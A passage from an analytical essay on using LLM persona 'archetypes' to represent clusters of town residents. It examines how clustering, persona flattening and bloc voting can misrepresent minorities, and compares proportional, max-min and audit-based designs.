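| 44 bus supporters and 8 supporters of step-free access | (44 × 8) / 52 × 58 | 393 |
| 48 who want little of either and 8 supporters of step-free access | (48 × 8) / 56 × 58 | 398 |
| 48 who want little of either and 44 bus supporters | (48 × 44) / 92 × 36 | 826 |

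The grouping with the lowest total squared error puts the eight with the bus supporters. Their joint centroid is about (7.5, 3.1), so people who score step-free access 9 get a delegate that scores it about 3. This causes the uneven squared errors mentioned earlier (41.5 for each of the eight, 1.4 for each bus supporter). A medoid would represent the eight even less well, because it would be a bus supporter who scores step-free access 2.

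The eight are equally far from both large groups, and k-means groups them with the bus supporters only because that group is slightly smaller. If three residents moved from the group of 48 to the bus supporters, k-means would put the eight with the remaining 45. Their delegate's bus score would then fall from 7.5 to about 2.5, even though none of the eight had changed their mind.

With the other groups unchanged, supporters of step-free access would need 22 members, or 19 per cent of a slightly larger town, to get their own archetype. Stronger feelings would not be enough, because even if all eight current supporters scored step-free access 10, merging them with the bus supporters would add only 494 to the total error, far below 826. Under k-medoids the group would need 35 members, because that method adds up ordinary distances and so gives less weight to people who are far away.

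If the group of 22 had its own archetype, however, the other 92 residents would share a delegate with a bus score of about 4.9, roughly three points too high for one group and three too low for the other. Two archetypes can't represent all three groups well, and who is represented badly depends on the sum of squared errors, which k-means tries to minimize.

In a town with such clearly separated groups, the silhouette score would be highest for three clusters, and using three would solve the problem. Real answers are more scattered, so eight people with a shared cause may look like a few odd members of a larger cluster. The calculation proves that k-means can fail to give a small group its own cluster, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real consultations. That depends on how many archetypes the council runs and how clearly its residents fall into groups.

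### Majorities that nobody belongs to

A minority can also disappear inside its own cluster when the council combines answers issue by issue. For example, three residents might each think the town can afford only two of three projects.

| | Bus lane | Ramps | Cycle path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second resident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third resident | No | Yes | Yes |
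| Majority on each issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An archetype built from the majority positions demands all three projects, a combination that every resident it represents considers unaffordable. The usual accuracy measures would not reveal this problem. The archetype agrees with each resident on two issues out of three, a match rate of 67 per cent. If it copied the first resident instead, it would agree with her on everything but with each of the others on only one issue. That match rate is 56 per cent, so a builder who chose the more accurate design would choose the combination of positions that no resident holds.

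The problem grows with the number of issues. If 70 per cent of a cluster agree with the majority on each of ten unrelated issues, fewer than 3 per cent hold the majority view on all ten. Real opinions are partly related, so the true share would be higher. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites decades of opinion research suggesting that most citizens form their views issue by issue, and that mainly the politically engaged hold consistent packages. Most clusters will therefore contain many combinations of views.

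People who belong to several minorities are at particular risk of being misrepresented. In a cluster of 100 residents, 20 might want night buses and 20 might want step-free bus stops, so the majority archetype rejects both. A wheelchair user who works nights and wants both would disagree with this delegate twice, while residents who want only one would disagree once. The totals don't show how many residents want both, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20. These residents may also need the two together, because a night bus is of little use to a wheelchair user if the stop has steps.

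The evidence for this third stage is mostly arithmetic, although language models make a related mistake. Shor and colleagues had 18 models predict policy opinions in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a US survey, from profiles of individual respondents. The models relied heavily on party membership and did substantially worse for rarer combinations such as Black Republicans. This is disappointing because supporters of simulated respondents often recommend them for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. The researchers conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough for practical use. The study tested personas of individuals, not archetypes, but a model that treats a Black Republican as a typical Republican could also treat the wheelchair user as a typical night worker.

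### How language models portray groups

Even if the eight get their own cluster, a language model still has to speak for them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, examined whether models portray groups as their members do or as outsiders do. They studied 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability, with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, answered from the perspective of each identity. The researchers collected 100 answers per identity from each source.

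They compared the texts using six measures of similarity. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons on the question of what life is like for a member of the group and 48 on two political questions. The table shows how often a model's text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote.

| Persona | Life as a member of the group (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
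|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. An archetype for supporters of step-free access might similarly bring up wheelchairs in a debate about parking fees, and leave out members who only want to get a pushchair up the steps. The models did not show this tendency on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

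Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Online text rarely identifies its author's background, and when it mentions a group, the writer may well be an outsider. People who write nothing online are missing altogether. The training data may therefore contain the least first-hand text from the residents who are hardest to survey.

The second problem is flattening, the loss of variety within a group. On nearly every measure, a model's 100 answers varied less than those of 100 people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only about three of the five answer categories. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described other people ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. The human answers were more complicated, and one participant used two sets of pronouns.

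Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards models for producing the most likely text. That explanation seems incomplete. The standard training objective rewards a model most when its probabilities match the real shares, so if 8 per cent of people say yes, the model should output yes 8 per cent of the time. Later training, which teaches models to give answers that people prefer, may narrow the range further, as Wang and colleagues suspect happened with the GPT models. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve the problem, because its sentences became nonsense before their meanings were as varied as people's.

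These were demographic personas, so the results carry over only partly to archetypes. Members of a preference cluster agree with each other by design, so there is less variety to lose. The model also has their own answers to work from, so it relies less on stereotypes. But on a new issue, it has to rely on its training data, and the members of a small cluster may well have the kind of experience that outsiders misdescribe.

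Some of the loss can occur even earlier, if the builders have a model write the archetype's description from members' comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested a similar task, in which models summarised 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing the opinions of participants who described their own view as a minority one. Some difference is to be expected, because a short summary has more room for common views. But an archetype's positions come mainly from its description, so a view that the summary leaves out is unlikely to surface in a negotiation.

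### Exaggerated differences between groups

More recent studies have also found that models make the members of a group too similar and place well-known groups too far apart. Bang and colleagues gave each persona a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then had the personas answer three US surveys. The table shows results from one of these surveys, with 14 questions on issues such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 would match real people.

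| Compared with real people | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Modest errors in the first two rows can produce a very large error in the third. Suppose two equally large parties differ by 1 point on average, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 2. Party then explains 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6 per cent, of the variation. If a model doubles the gap and halves the spread, party explains 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Republicans who want stricter climate policy then almost disappear from the simulation, although neither error is specific to them.

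GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme in every row, so the problem has not gone away with better models. The comparison is slightly unfair, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions together while the other two answered them separately. Having its earlier answers in view may have made it more consistent.

Adding randomness did not solve the problem either. On Qwen, methods that loosened the link between party and opinion also made the personas unreliable. When questioned repeatedly, they were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people were over ten days. This would make them useless as delegates. The dissenting Republican wants stricter climate policy every time, so an agent that supports it in one run out of five does not represent her.

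*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found similar exaggeration in four models, using the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. This is one of the most extreme cases. Across the whole US survey, the median excess was only about 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest, and often more.

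These errors could mislead a council about whom to represent. Chen and colleagues used the models to identify the demographic group with the most extreme view on each question. The results were wrong in half of the US cases and in most of the international ones. On the international questions, the models also produced large divisions where people barely differed, in up to 41 per cent of cases. If a council used simulated residents to decide where archetypes were needed, it might assign one to a conflict that doesn't exist and have none left for the eight.

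Models also exaggerate differences between groups where there is no political disagreement. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) reports that three versions of GPT-3.5 and Titan produced differences between men and women on topics where the researchers expected none. The GPT-3.5 versions also overstated gender differences on weather and climate compared with real answers. These models are old, but the newer results suggest the same pattern.

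Other studies have found the opposite error, with da Silva and colleagues reporting that most models made demographic groups too similar. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that personas became more alike as their descriptions grew richer. In one Qwen model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell by nearly 60 per cent between the simplest and the richest descriptions. These distances don't directly measure differences of opinion, but the models' answers had a similar problem. On political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, groups that disagreed more in reality did not reliably disagree more in the simulations. For GPT-4o on websites, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was −0.37, so larger real disagreements tended to go with more similar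 simulated answers.

Both errors can occur in the same model. Training data contain a lot of text about how Democrats and Republicans differ, but very little about which groups like which websites. In a town, a model would probably exaggerate a familiar conflict between drivers and cyclists and overlook a local one about the steps outside the library. This imbalance in the training data would explain much of the contradiction, though no study here has tested it directly.

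Whether minority views disappear also depends on the form of the question. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that models asked for the whole distribution of a group's answers made ideological groups, especially liberals, look less united than they were. A councillor who wants advice can ask for such a distribution, but a delegate with a single vote has to choose one answer, which leaves out the minority within its cluster even if the model described the cluster perfectly.

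### Do human representatives do any better?

One could reply that existing representatives lose minority views too. Opinion polls miss people who don't respond, and a council that listens to the 40 residents at an evening meeting misses nearly everyone else. Elected politicians do not seem to know their voters well either. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate public support for eight policies. Across more than 10,000 estimates, the politicians made large errors and were hardly better than ordinary citizens. They were no more accurate about their own party's voters.

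This weakens any argument that compares archetypes with perfect representation. However, Walgrave and colleagues asked about the general public and party electorates, which are large groups. Politicians might know a small group better, for instance because its members come to their office, or they might know it worse. The eight can also organise and contradict a councillor in public. If an archetype is already presented as their representative, the council may see less reason to invite them. Wang and colleagues point to research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to simulate blindness, and to carers who pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted inclusion and less stigma.

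One study, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), compared human and AI errors about the same group. The researchers asked 500 American partisans six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, and how a typical member of the other party would answer them. They then asked chatbots playing a typical Democrat or Republican the same questions. The errors are in standard deviations.

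| Whose views | Error of the opposing party's members | Error of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| Democrats | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The chatbots estimated Republicans' views much more accurately than Democrats did, but estimated Democrats' views less accurately than Republicans did. They also exaggerated the conflict between the parties, whose real averages were 0.42 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, while the chatbots' averages were 1.49 points apart. Whether an AI persona improves on human judgement therefore depends on whose judgement it replaces. The chatbots were demographic personas of two very large groups, so these results are weak evidence about small clusters, but the same comparison would work well for archetypes.

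A council could give its archetypes, several councillors and a few ordinary residents the same background material and ask them to estimate how each cluster answered a set of new questions. It could add a conventional poll that costs as much as the archetypes. The council could then check which estimates came closest to the members' own answers. It would need to compare the errors cluster by cluster, because a town-wide average mostly reflects the large groups. Some questions should cut across familiar political lines.

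Small groups make such a test expensive. If answers within a cluster have a standard deviation of 2, the council needs about 60 members to estimate their average to within half a point. A random sample would need 750 residents to include 60 from a group that makes up 8 per cent of the town, so it would be cheaper to seek them out. The council would also have to visit some residents who ignored the original survey. Otherwise it would check the archetypes against the same incomplete data it used to build them, and the test could not detect that anyone was missing.

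## Which designs keep minority views represented?

In the example town, the council could add a third archetype so that the eight supporters of step-free access don't get a delegate that opposes them. A real council does not know in advance how many small groups it has or which of them would lose out, so it needs a rule that works without this knowledge. Researchers have developed several such rules, mostly for selecting written statements or simulating populations. None of the studies below gave real people an archetype as their delegate, so their results only partly apply here.

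### Groups that are large enough

The best-developed rules come from the theory of committee elections. If n people elect a committee of k members, each member corresponds to n/k people. Justified representation requires that in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same candidate, at least one person approves of somebody on the committee.

If the candidates are possible archetypes and the town can have only two, a group needs 50 of the 100 residents to qualify. With k archetypes, a group needs at least 100/k residents, so the guarantee covers the eight only when k is 13 or more. With fewer archetypes, the council may still give them one, but the rule does not require it. In the traffic dispute, with 4,000 residents and eight archetypes, the rule protects only groups of 500 or more.

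The threshold also depends on who answers. If the council gets 48 forms and only two come from the eight, as in the earlier example, their guarantee starts at 24 archetypes (48/24 = 2). *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) defines a slightly more generous threshold, the Droop quota, as more than n/(k + 1) people. It would protect the eight starting at k = 12 archetypes.

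Justified representation is a weak requirement even for groups above the threshold. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that two very popular opinions may satisfy it on a slate of seven, leaving the other five places unconstrained. The slate can also misrepresent how common each view is. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side satisfies the requirement but makes the group look evenly split.

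*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes balanced justified representation, a requirement for a slate of k statements representing n people. Each person is matched to one statement, and each statement gets the same number of people, apart from rounding. The slate fails if some statement would give every member of a group of at least n/k people a certain level of satisfaction, while the statements they were matched to leave all of them below that level.

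### Letting a language model write the candidates

In an ordinary election the candidates are known. Fish and colleagues wanted to choose from all the statements anyone could write, so they gave a language model two jobs. It predicts how a person would rate a statement, and it writes statements that a given set of people might agree on. An algorithm, not the model, then picks the slate:

1. Look for the statement that n/k of the remaining people would rate highest, judged by the least satisfied person among them.
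2. Add it to the slate and match those people to it.
3. Remove them and repeat until there are k statements.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would always satisfy balanced justified representation. Suppose a group of n/k people would all rate some statement 5 out of 6. The property requires that at least one of them be matched to a statement they rate 5 or higher. When the first member is matched, the whole group is still available, so the algorithm can choose the statement they all rate 5. It chooses a different one only if everyone matched to that one rates it at least 5. In either case, the first member gets a statement they rate at least 5.

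GPT-4o predicted people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 with an average error of 0.93. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. It was poor at identifying which people could agree with each other, so Fish and colleagues used balanced k-means and nearest neighbours to find candidate groups and had the model write a statement for each.

The researchers piloted the process in August 2024 with 100 US residents, who described their views on abortion in their own words. The process produced five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights, one was against, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or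 "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

The result is impressive but somewhat inflated, because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings. A council could not do that with votes on future proposals. A simple prompt that asked GPT-4o for five statements also did well, with 78 people in the top two categories. The algorithm's advantage was clearer for groups. For each slate, the researchers looked for the largest group of people who would all have reached some level of satisfaction with one statement from the other slate but fell short of that level with the one they were matched to. That group had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simple prompt's.

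Those five people gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to qualify, so leaving them out of the slate doesn't break the rule. The same would be true of the eight supporters of step-free access.

### When the model makes mistakes

The proof assumes perfect predictions. Boehmer and colleagues worked out what can still be guaranteed when predictions are imperfect. If predicted ratings can be off by up to β levels, the guarantee covers a group only when all its members would rate the same alternative statement more than 2β levels above the one they have now. If the model finds statements with only a share γ of the best statement's support, a group has to be 1/γ times as large to qualify for the guarantee.

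If γ is 0.8, the threshold with 13 archetypes rises from 8 people to 10, so the guarantee covers the group of eight only from k = 17. Prediction error weakens the guarantee more. β is the largest error, not the average, and an average error of 0.93 means that some errors were bigger than one level. Even if β were 1, a group could be two levels worse off than necessary on a seven-level scale. The guarantee is therefore more useful for designing a process than as a promise to residents.

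Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that 10 per cent of the people control 10 per cent of the words. They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For comparison, they clustered the texts and had GPT-4o write one statement per cluster, a method similar to the one many builders use to make archetypes. They then sampled 100 statements that PROSE had generated along the way and counted how many revealed a group with a justified complaint. The share was 5 per cent for PROSE and 37 per cent for clustering on the Bowling Green data, and 10 to 19 per cent for PROSE and 17 to 30 per cent for clustering on the drug reviews.

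This suggests that clustering people before describing each cluster loses groups that a proportional rule would keep. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings in this test, with a different prompt, and no residents checked them. PROSE also takes a lot of computation for the number of people it covers. Each run took 31 to 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens (short pieces of text) for at most 80 people.

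### From statements to personas

To select archetypes this way, a council has to change how it scores the candidates. A statement stays the same after people rate it, but an archetype has to answer questions nobody has asked yet, so residents might like its description and still disagree with its votes. The council should therefore score archetypes by their answers, as Nguyen and colleagues do. But their method minimises the average distance, which doesn't guarantee representation to any group. The council could build the same kind of pool of agents and select from it with a proportional rule instead.

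Archetypes should be allowed to represent groups of different sizes. A slate of statements can show how common a view is only by giving it more statements or more words, but an archetype can come with the number of people it represents. If the town had three archetypes with 33 or 34 principals each, the first could represent 34 of the residents at (2, 2) and the second 33 of the bus supporters. The third would represent everyone else, which means 14 people from one large group, 11 from the other, and the eight. The best position for the worst-off among them is about (5, 4.9), which is more than four points from all of them.

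Fish and colleagues suggest a final check that carries over well to agents. Participants vote on each other's statements alongside the finished slate, and the organisers adopt the slate only if the votes reveal no group with a justified complaint. A council could similarly show residents how their archetype and a few rival agents answered a new proposal, and count how many people prefer the same rival.

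### Proportionally fair clustering

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) applies the n/k idea directly to clusters, without statements or approvals. A set of k agents is proportional if no group of at least n/k people would all be closer to the same other agent than to their nearest one in the set.

Their motivating example shows that k-means can also fail large groups. It has three groups, each with a third of the population. One has very scattered opinions and is far from the other two, which are compact and close to each other. K-means gives two agents to the scattered group, because that removes the most squared error, and makes the two compact groups share the third. A proportional solution gives each group one agent. The proportional rule doesn't require knowing which groups need protection, because it applies to any set of people who are numerous enough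 and have similar views.

A perfectly proportional set of agents does not always exist. Suppose six people live in two distant villages, each with three residents and three candidate agents. They can have three agents in total, so any two people are entitled to one. One village will get at most one agent. In each village, every candidate is at a distance of 1 from one resident, 2 from another and 4 from the third, with the order rotating between candidates. Whichever candidate the village gets, two of its residents could halve their distance by switching to the same other candidate.

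Chen and colleagues therefore look for nearly proportional solutions, using a method called Greedy Capture. It draws a circle around every possible agent and grows all the circles at the same speed. As soon as a circle contains n/k people (rounded up) who have no agent yet, the agent at its centre becomes theirs. The circles of chosen agents keep growing and take in anyone else they reach who has no agent.

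Greedy Capture ensures that no group of n/k people could all get more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times closer to their delegate by switching to the same other agent. In 2026, Cookson and colleagues used a computer search to show that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.15 for every way of measuring distance. They also cite earlier work that lowers Greedy Capture's factor to 2 for ordinary straight-line distance, which the example town uses. Even then, a large group might have a delegate four points away when another agent was two points from all of them.

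With three archetypes in the example town, a circle needs 34 people. The agents at (2, 2) and (8, 2) qualify at once. The eight never do, so they join one of these two agents when its circle reaches 7.6 points. This fills only two of the three places, so the council can give the third to the eight. The threshold of 13 archetypes is therefore a worst case. A small group can often get a delegate with far fewer archetypes if the large groups are compact and leave places unused.

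Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, connect this guarantee for groups to one for individuals. Individual fairness requires an agent no farther from the nurse than the edge of the smallest circle centered on her that includes n/k residents. They prove that any method that nearly achieves one kind of fairness also nearly achieves the other. The nurse could therefore ask the council how many residents have views like hers and how far her delegate may be from her. If few residents have similar views, that distance may be large.

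The rule also ignores how many agents a group has, because it considers only each person's distance to the nearest agent. According to *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023), it can allow a large group to have one agent while a much smaller group has ten. This does little harm if each archetype's vote is weighted by the number of people it represents. But in a discussion where every archetype gets the same speaking time, the small group would dominate.

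### Protecting the worst-off

Someone with very unusual views gets nothing from a proportional rule. Max-min objectives start with exactly that person. They choose the design whose worst-off member is as well off as possible. For archetypes, this means replacing the average in the representation gap with a maximum:

minimise over sets of agents L: max over people h of min over agents l in L of dist(h, l)

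Computer scientists call this the k-center problem. In preference training, the best-known example is *MaxMin-RLHF*, the 2024 method mentioned earlier that learns a reward model for each cluster. It then trains a single language model for everybody, with the goal

maximise over models π: min over clusters c of (average reward of π's answers for cluster c)

The number of people in each cluster does not affect the max-min position. In the example town, a single agent at the centroid would be 6.4 points from the eight but only about 3 from everyone else. At the max-min position, about (5, 4.9), it would be 4.1 points from all three groups. Fish and colleagues use the same principle on a smaller scale when they ask GPT-4o for a statement that maximises the lowest agreement within a group.

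With two archetypes, the max-min solution gives the eight their own delegate at (5, 9) and the other 92 residents a shared one at (5, 2). Nobody is more than 3 points from their delegate. If the archetypes were at (2, 2) and (8, 2) instead, the eight would be 7.6 points from the nearest one.

This leaves the 92 with a bus score that neither large group holds, and the average distance rises from 0.6 to 2.8 points. The result is even worse if archetypes have to copy real residents, because one of the large groups then gets a delegate with the other's view on buses, 6 points from its own.

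Max-min solutions are also sensitive to individuals. Suppose the town has three archetypes, all in the right place, and one new resident arrives at (10, 10). The newcomer is now the worst off, so the best max-min solution moves the delegate of the eight to (7.5, 9.5), halfway between them and the newcomer. One person has changed the bus score of eight others' delegate from 5 to 7.5. Anyone who understood this could exaggerate on the form. Using clusters reduces the problem because a single person no longer counts as a group, but someone must again decide who gets a cluster. Rewards also have to be comparable, because a cluster whose members rate everything low will always look worst off.

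Chen and colleagues give an example in which no choice of agents satisfies both the proportional and max-min rules. Three agents must represent six people. Two people are at the same position, two more are 1 unit away from them, and the last two are each extremely far from everyone else. The proportional rule requires an agent for each pair, so one of the isolated people has no agent nearby. The max-min rule gives each isolated person an agent and has the two pairs share the third, which is at most 1 unit from any of them.

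In that case, the max-min result seems better to me than the proportional one, because the pairs lose so little.

If the pairs were eight points apart instead of one, the choice would be much harder, because several people would then lose a lot to help one person.

### Keeping outliers and variety

A council can also leave its archetypes as they are and deal separately with the people they fit badly. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, do this in simulations. APS stands for Adaptive Prototype Simulation, a way to simulate millions of people without running a language model for each of them. The simulated people have profiles based on respondents to the World Values Survey, and in each round the system runs the model for only three kinds of them:

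- Prototypes answer for themselves, and similar people nearby receive a mixture of their answers.
- Single outliers, whose profiles are farthest from the median, answer only for themselves.
- Audit cases are a random sample of the people who received their answers from prototypes. The model answers for them directly, which shows how far off the prototypes' answers were.

The audit corrects the totals. If h_i is the answer that person i received (1 for yes, 0 for no), y_i the answer the model gives for them directly, and ψ the chance of an audit, then

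corrected share = (1/N) × Σ over everyone of h_i + (1/N) × Σ over audited people of (y_i − h_i)/ψ

Suppose the archetypes in the example town imply that nobody wants step-free access. The council asks 25 of the 100 residents, so ψ is 0.25, and two of them say yes. The corrected count is 2/0.25 = 8, which is the true number. But the council knows only two of the eight by name, and the other six still have the wrong delegate. In APS, even the audited people keep their old answers in later rounds. This is fine for a forecast, but a council would have to move the two residents to a better delegate and treat the audit result as a reason to look for others like them.

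Both safeguards helped in a simulation of 10,000 people that compared versions with the same number of model calls. Treating outliers separately raised the share of people whose answers matched a full simulation from 59 to 66 per cent. Audits cut the difference between the system's distribution of answers and the full simulation's from 0.075 to 0.019, where 0 means identical. With 10 million people and eight rounds, the system needed about 210,000 calls instead of 80 million. The difference in distributions was still small, at 0.094, but only 54 per cent of individuals had the right answer out of five options.

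These figures compare APS with a full simulation by the same model, not with real people, so they don't measure how accurately the model represents a minority's views. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that APS finds every minority opinion. In the example town, the median position is (5, 2). The eight are 7 points from it and everyone else is 3 points away, so APS would pick out exactly those eight. It would miss a small group with moderate views, who are near the median but far from both large groups. The number of outliers also grows much more slowly than the population. With the study's settings, a population 1,000 times larger has only about 16 times as many outliers.

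Bang and colleagues address a different problem, the loss of variety within a group, with latent-predisposition personas. Besides demographic details, each persona gets a level of political engagement, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and, unless it is highly engaged, some stable disagreements with its own party. The prompt might describe a persona as noticeably more liberal on climate policy than most people who share its general politics. Personas with little interest in politics have such disagreements on about four issues out of five. The researchers then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match real survey results within each party.

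The method was tested with two open models on three US surveys. When all personas were about as consistent as real people, the method's personas had the lowest error in the correlations between opinions in all six combinations of model and survey. On the survey discussed earlier, their error with Qwen was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Unlike the unreliable alternatives mentioned earlier, they also switched sides about as often as people did when asked again (7.4 per cent, against 8.1 per cent for people).

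The gains were smaller elsewhere. With GPT-6.1-Sol, which does not provide the probabilities that the method needs to make answers consistent, the personas did worse than the best alternative after adjustment within parties. The personas also overreacted to slanted news, which moved real people by 0.10 standard deviations on average and Qwen's personas by 0.39 to 0.48. A dissenting delegate might therefore be too easily persuaded.

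For delegation, the main limitation is that the disagreements are random. The simulation contains roughly the right kinds of Republicans who want stricter climate policy, but none of them corresponds to a particular voter. A council could keep the format and fill in real disagreements, for example by telling the nurse's delegate that she cares noticeably more about early buses than most of her cluster. Bang and colleagues found that a stated disagreement does not carry over to issues the prompt leaves out, so the council would have to ask her again when a new subject came up.

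### Agreement in every group

Polis protects groups at a later stage, when it decides which statements to highlight. For each opinion group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies these probabilities to get the statement's "group-informed consensus" score. A statement scores well only if every group tends to support it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the general idea a "bridging hypothesis", under which a statement is representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it.

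Suppose the example town votes on two statements. Ninety per cent of each large group and one of the eight support "Spend nothing on ramps". Sixty per cent of each large group and all of the eight support "Add a ramp whenever a building needs renovation anyway".

| | Support in the whole town | Score with three groups | Score if the eight share a group with the bus supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing on ramps | 84% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.70 |
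| Add ramps during renovations | 63% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.40 |

The eight can effectively block the more popular statement when the clustering finds three groups. When it finds only two, they can't, and the ranking of the statements reverses. The measure therefore protects only groups that the clustering has already found.

Group-informed consensus also favours proposals that people already find acceptable. If the eight want a ramp at the library this year and most other residents do not, their demand will score close to zero however urgent it is. An archetype could still argue for the ramp, because a delegate does not need everyone's agreement to state its principals' position. The method is therefore better for finding compromises between archetypes than for deciding what each of them should say. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using such summaries to make binding decisions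 at all, and see them instead as a way to help a public understand itself.

### Choosing between the designs

The table compares the designs by what they would do for a council.

| Design | Who has protection | Who pays | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced slate (Fish and colleagues, Boehmer and colleagues) | Groups of at least n/k who agree on a statement | Smaller groups, who may share a leftover place | Written opinions from everyone |
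| Proportionally fair clustering (Chen and colleagues) | Groups of at least n/k with similar answers, up to a factor of about 2 | Isolated people and very small groups | Comparable answers from everyone or a large random sample |
| Max-min | Whoever is worst off, regardless of numbers | Large groups, who may have to share a delegate | Scores that mean the same for everyone |
| Outliers and audits (Zheng and colleagues) | People far from the median, as far as the budget allows | The council, through extra queries, and unusual people near the median | A profile of everyone and new answers from a sample |
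| Latent predispositions (Bang and colleagues) | Variety within groups, but no particular person | Real dissenters, who still have no delegate of their own | Survey totals, preferably for each party |
| Group-informed consensus (Polis) | Every group that the clustering has found | Groups whose demands others reject | Votes on shared statements |

The council could combine these designs. It could start with Greedy Capture, which fills two of three places in the example town, and give the last place to the residents farthest from any chosen agent. Requiring a minimum group size for that place, perhaps five people, would limit the influence of a single extreme answer. Anyone still far from every archetype could get an individual agent or a phone call. The council could then audit a random sample to check whether the archetypes fail some residents whose answers looked ordinary on the form.

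The minimum of five is a political choice that no formula can settle. A lower minimum protects more people but requires more archetypes, each based on less evidence. The council should publish the minimum before it collects the answers, because afterwards it could work out which groups would fall just short.

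## What happens when archetypes vote and bargain for their clusters?

Well-chosen archetypes can still produce the wrong decision, because the result also depends on how a council counts their votes. Suppose 100 residents belong to three clusters, and each archetype knows how many of its members support a new proposal. The council can have each archetype cast all its members' votes as one bloc or split them in proportion to its members' views.

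| Cluster | Members | Supporters | Bloc vote | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 | 40 for | 22 for, 18 against |
| B | 40 | 22 | 40 for | 22 for, 18 against |
| C | 20 | 2 | 20 against | 2 for, 18 against |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 80 for, 20 against | 46 for, 54 against |

Every archetype states its cluster's majority view correctly, yet the bloc votes pass a proposal that 54 of the 100 residents oppose. Bloc voting counts 36 opponents in clusters A and B as supporters, but only two supporters in C as opponents. A proposal could win by 60 to 40 with even fewer supporters, as few as 32, if 21 of them were in A and 11 in C. With many clusters of equal size, a proposal can pass with the support of little more than a quarter of the residents.

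Split votes restore the true count, and the council doesn't need to know which residents are supporters. Each archetype has to estimate a percentage, which is harder than naming the more popular side, but small mistakes then have small effects. If A's archetype estimates support at 49 per cent instead of 55, a bloc vote moves 40 votes to the other side, while a split vote moves two or three.

A language model that answers "yes" 55 per cent of the time does not have the same effect if each answer decides a whole bloc's vote. The proposal would get 46 votes on average but still pass about 35 times out of 100.

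When people choose several projects at once, the archetype has to cast a set of complete ballots that reflects the combinations they want, because the percentages for each project don't show those combinations.

### What proxy voting adds

Bloc votes resemble proxy voting, in which people who don't vote transfer their vote to somebody who does. Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016), in *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, worked out when this brings a decision closer to what the whole population wants. In their model, each person's opinion is a point in space and only a few people vote. Everyone else gets the nearest voter as a proxy, and each proxy's vote counts for all of their followers. The proxies are people voting their own views, so the closest equivalent is an archetype built from a medoid.

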